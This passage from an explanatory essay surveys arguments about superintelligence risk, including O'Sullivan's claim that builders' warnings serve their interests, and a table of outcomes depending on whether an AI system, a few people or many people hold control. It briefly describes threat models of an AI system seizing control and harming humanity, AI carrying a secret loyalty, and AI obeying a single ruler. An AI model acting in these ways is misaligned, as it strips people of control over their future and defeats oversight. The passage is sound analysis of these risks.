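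*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Kapoor and Narayanan's policies may be right for the opposite reason to the one they give. If AI is unusually dangerous, a country has even more reason not to slow down its defences while its adversaries improve their weapons. People who disagree about superintelligence can therefore still agree on measures such as protecting hospital computers.

### Whether talk of superintelligence serves its builders

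James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a more suspicious argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema (O'Sullivan, 2025). He observes that some of the loudest warnings come from people like Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who are building the technology, and calls this "politics masked as predictions". He argues that if AI might destroy the world, its makers look like the only people who can save it, and they can ask for huge investments, light regulation and control over the decisions. Meanwhile, he says, governments pay less attention to harms already happening, such as algorithms that dictate warehouse workers' movements and automated weapons that select targets.

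The people who issue these warnings may well benefit from them, but the warnings can still be true, just as a company that sells smoke alarms can profit from accurate warnings about house fires. Rendall and colleagues note that many of the leading experts who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI were independent of the industry. Yudkowsky and Soares don't fit O'Sullivan's description, because they want to stop companies from building superintelligence at all.

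O'Sullivan's argument is stronger when it concerns talk of a race. Rendall and colleagues agree with him, reporting that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from technology companies that want fewer rules. His complaint about attention also has some merit, because legislators have limited time. But the two sets of problems overlap. A law that let outsiders inspect a company's AI could help expose both an unfair system for managing warehouse staff and a secret loyalty.

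### Who holds control, and what they want

The table shows the outcomes different writers expect from each combination of control and values. Whoever is in control has good values, roughly, if they want people in general to do well. Most writers ignore the case in which a benevolent AI system rules, but the philosopher Morgan Luck argues that domination by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad.

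| Who holds control | Good values | Bad values |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | Luck: its rule might not be so bad. Bostrom: a perfectly moral system might still prefer to use our atoms for happier beings. | Yudkowsky and Soares: everyone dies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung: people permanently lose control of their future, and may die out. |
| A few people | Aschenbrenner: the United States uses its lead to make AI safe, then oversees international rules. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung: the situation is unstable, because probably nobody can be trusted with so much power. | Davidson and colleagues: a coup, possibly atrocities, and a government that might last indefinitely. |
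| Many people | Andreessen: competition spreads the benefits to everybody. Amodei: biology advances by decades in a few years. | Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung: if safeguards stay weak, somebody eventually causes a catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan: attackers do real harm, but a resilient society can recover. |

Who holds control can also change. Many people could hand over so many decisions to AI that they ended up in the top row, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. If a few well-meaning people hold control, they will eventually die or retire, and their successors may want something else. George Washington gave up the presidency after two terms, and for nearly a century and a half no later president served more than two. Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940 and a fourth in 1944, but he had to persuade voters, which a ruler whose AI systems obeyed only him would not have to do.
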